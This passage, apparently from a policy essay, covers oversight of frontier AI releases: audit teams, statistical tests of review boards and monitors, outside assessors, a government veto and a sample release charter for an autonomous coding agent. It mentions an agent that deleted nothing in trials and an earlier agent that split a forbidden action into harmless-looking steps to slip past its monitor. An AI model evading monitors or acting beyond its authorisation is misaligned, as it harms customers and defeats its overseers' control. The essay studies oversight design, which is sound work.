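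An internal audit team could do that checking. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) wants such a team to tell the directors whether the company's risk management works. Gomez and colleagues include release decisions and overrides in the team's remit. They expect audits of decision-making to be cheap, cause little delay and stay valid longer than tests of a model, because new ways of misusing a model can quickly make its tests obsolete. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture an audit team, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors recognise a bad practice. An audit might find that the chief executive had overruled five of six objections, but it couldn't establish whether those five were right.

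### How a board could measure its misses

A company could estimate how often a review board misses flaws by sending it test submissions with planted flaws. A board that misses a share m of planted flaws has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all of them in n independent tests. If the board does catch them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%.

| Tests | Misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
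|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 30 | 1 | about 15% |
| 60 | 0 | about 5% |

A board that passes all 30 tests could still miss one flaw in ten. The company also needs to submit files without flaws, because a board that rejected everything would pass all of these tests.

An AI company may review only a dozen major models a year, so its review panel would recognise 30 invented ones as fake. To test the panel, the company could alter copies of real safety cases, for example by deleting an unfavourable result or overstating how many attacks a filter blocked. Someone outside the panel would keep a list of the changes and reveal it before the real decision. Automated monitors are much easier to test, because staff can run them on thousands of examples of bad behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR has already run such a stress test on OpenAI's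 monitors.

A blind second review gives an estimate of how many flaws were missed, without anyone having to invent flaws as a test. Two panels read the same real files without seeing each other's conclusions. Suppose one finds 12 serious flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second panel found half of the flaws that the first panel found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at roughly 20. Together the panels found 16, so they missed about 4. This estimate assumes that the panels' mistakes are unrelated. If some flaws are hard for everyone to see, the panels will have missed more than 4.

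Both methods are poor at measuring whether a board catches new kinds of danger, because testers can only plant flaws they can imagine and second reviewers have much the same training as the first. Suppose a board misses 5% of familiar dangers but 80% of new kinds, and 30% of future dangers are new. Its overall miss rate is then 27.5%, but tests that cover only familiar dangers would put it at about 5%. Reviewers who expect tests may also read more carefully than they would in an ordinary week, which would be a benefit if the tests never stopped. A bad score is still a clear reason to change something, but a good score is mainly evidence of diligence and competence with known problems.

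### The cost of blocking a safe model

Any review design that catches more harm will probably also hold back some harmless models, and users will lose the benefits of those models, which could include faster medical research. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but he still wants companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

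A careful company may also lose customers to careless ones. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and delaying it for two more months of work would halve that chance. If customers who leave during the delay raise a rival's chance of causing a disaster by 0.3 percentage points, the delay still reduces the total risk by 0.7 points. If they raise it by 1.5 points, the delay increases the total risk by 0.5 points.

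Whether a rival's release is a good reason to release a model depends a lot on the type of danger. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a second one protects few people. But if the danger is that the company's own model escapes its control, a rival's launch does nothing to reduce it. People who want a release will be tempted to cite rivals' models in both cases, so it makes sense for somebody else to judge whether the argument applies, as Anthropic's policy requires when much depends on it.

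*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds another argument for staying ahead, that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices. Anthropic's new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and those companies often become interested in it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a safety-minded leader also makes its rivals race faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Neither author measures which effect is larger, so reviewers should be cautious about approving a risky model on the grounds that it keeps a responsible company in front.

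### Three positions on what is enough

Some people would rely on stronger internal gatekeeping. Employees know the models best, can look at secret material and can stop a run within minutes. Schuett and colleagues agree that internal boards get information more easily. Berg's risk managers were employees too, and they prevented many bad loans. A company could adopt all the rules discussed so far without waiting for Congress, and its directors could enforce them.

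One objection is that whoever adopts the rules can also drop them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A bank loses money when its loans go bad, which gives it a reason to keep good risk managers, but an AI company would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

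A second group thinks internal review works only if outsiders can check it. Amodei gave them an argument in September when he conceded that Anthropic still chooses "what to include and omit" from its safety reports (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside assessors can find what a company left out if they get to see it.

So far, outside reviewers work largely on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. The newer arrangements are better in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid project. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and will publish which access requests OpenAI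 refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on access and can have confidential details removed, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work. If an employee tells the team something important, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The team may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. None of these terms would let the team stop a release. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

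Others therefore argue that only a government power to block releases is enough. Khan points out that disclosure and lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe. A law would also bind careless rivals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that governments should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Its June framework offers several versions of this power. An agency might fine a company, ban further releases until the company corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court or let it act only on listed violations.

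The wording of such a power determines how much it can do. Under Anthropic's draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It is hard to show that a danger is imminent when nobody has measured it, so this requirement would put the government in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after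 similar criticism from safety advocates.

Opponents of a government veto have serious arguments too. Officials could abuse it for political ends, and a mistake by one agency could hold back every company at once. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and expects a shortage of specialists to limit its work more than computing power would. There is still no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, including loss of control. However, Khan counts only about five leading developers, few enough for the government to assess them itself.

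The evidence from other fields, above all the Gujarat experiment, favors the second position over the first. It can't settle whether a government veto is also necessary, which depends more on how companies behave under competition and how well a new agency would work. Both of the stronger positions still need an internal body, since outsiders are unlikely to be there when a strange message first appears in a log.

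### A charter for one release

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that can work on customers' software for several days without supervision. The main known danger is that the agent does something the customer has not authorised, such as deleting files. A one-page charter for the review might read as follows.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Do fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions include an unauthorised action that the monitor fails to block? Does anything in the file suggest a worse danger? |
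| Scope | The panel reviews the agent before staff use it, before release and after any major change to its tools or safeguards. |
| Burden of proof | The project team must show that the answer is safe, using 95% upper limits. Missing evidence counts against release. |
| Roles | The team writes a safety case, and a researcher who already doubts it writes a reply. Five people who worked on neither document write down their verdicts before they meet. |
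| Power | Release needs four votes out of five. The panel may approve a smaller trial instead. |
| Independence | A committee of directors appoints the panel for three years, with two members from outside the company. Pay is fixed. Only the committee can remove a member, and never because of a verdict. |
| Deadline | The panel has 21 days and may take 14 more. If it still has no answer, the committee decides, and the agent waits until then. |
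| Override | Only the committee can overrule the panel, by four fifths of its votes. It publishes its reasons within 30 days. |
| Records | Staff keep every objection, including withdrawn ones. Outside assessors can read the full file. |
| Testing the panel | Each year the panel judges 30 files with planted flaws and 30 sound ones. |

The team submits a good file. The agent did nothing unauthorised in 150 long trial sessions, which puts the upper limit on such actions at about 2% of sessions. In a separate test, the monitor blocked all 30 unauthorised actions that staff planted, so it probably misses no more than 10%. Multiplying the two limits gives about 0.2%, or 2 sessions in 1,000, which is twice what the charter allows. (Either limit could be wrong, so the product is somewhat less certain than 95%.)

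Under a pro-approval mandate, the agent would almost certainly be released that week, because nothing has failed in 180 tests. Under the charter, the panel uses its extension. Long sessions take days, so the team instead plants 30 more unauthorised actions, and the monitor blocks those too. The upper limit on the monitor's miss rate falls to 5%, and the product of the two upper limits is now just under 0.1%.

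In her reply, the researcher is unconvinced because all 60 planted actions were single, obvious commands, whereas an earlier version of the agent had once split a forbidden action into small steps that looked harmless. If a fifth of real attempts were split this way and the monitor missed half of them, it would miss 14% of attempts overall, and the final figure would be almost 0.3%. She has only one example and can't prove either assumption.

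Three members vote for release and two against, which is too few votes to approve it. Four members agree to a 30-day trial with 100 customers, in which the agent works only on copies of their software. That same week, a rival releases a similar agent with hardly any published tests, and the chief executive asks the directors to overrule the panel. They refuse, because the rival's launch doesn't reduce the chance that their own agent will delete a customer's files.

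The delay might cost the company $20 million in sales. If a full release could lead to $500 million in damage that the trial would prevent, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 4%. The directors can't tell whether it is, but by the end of the month they will have logs from 100 customers and can count how often the agent splits up a forbidden action.
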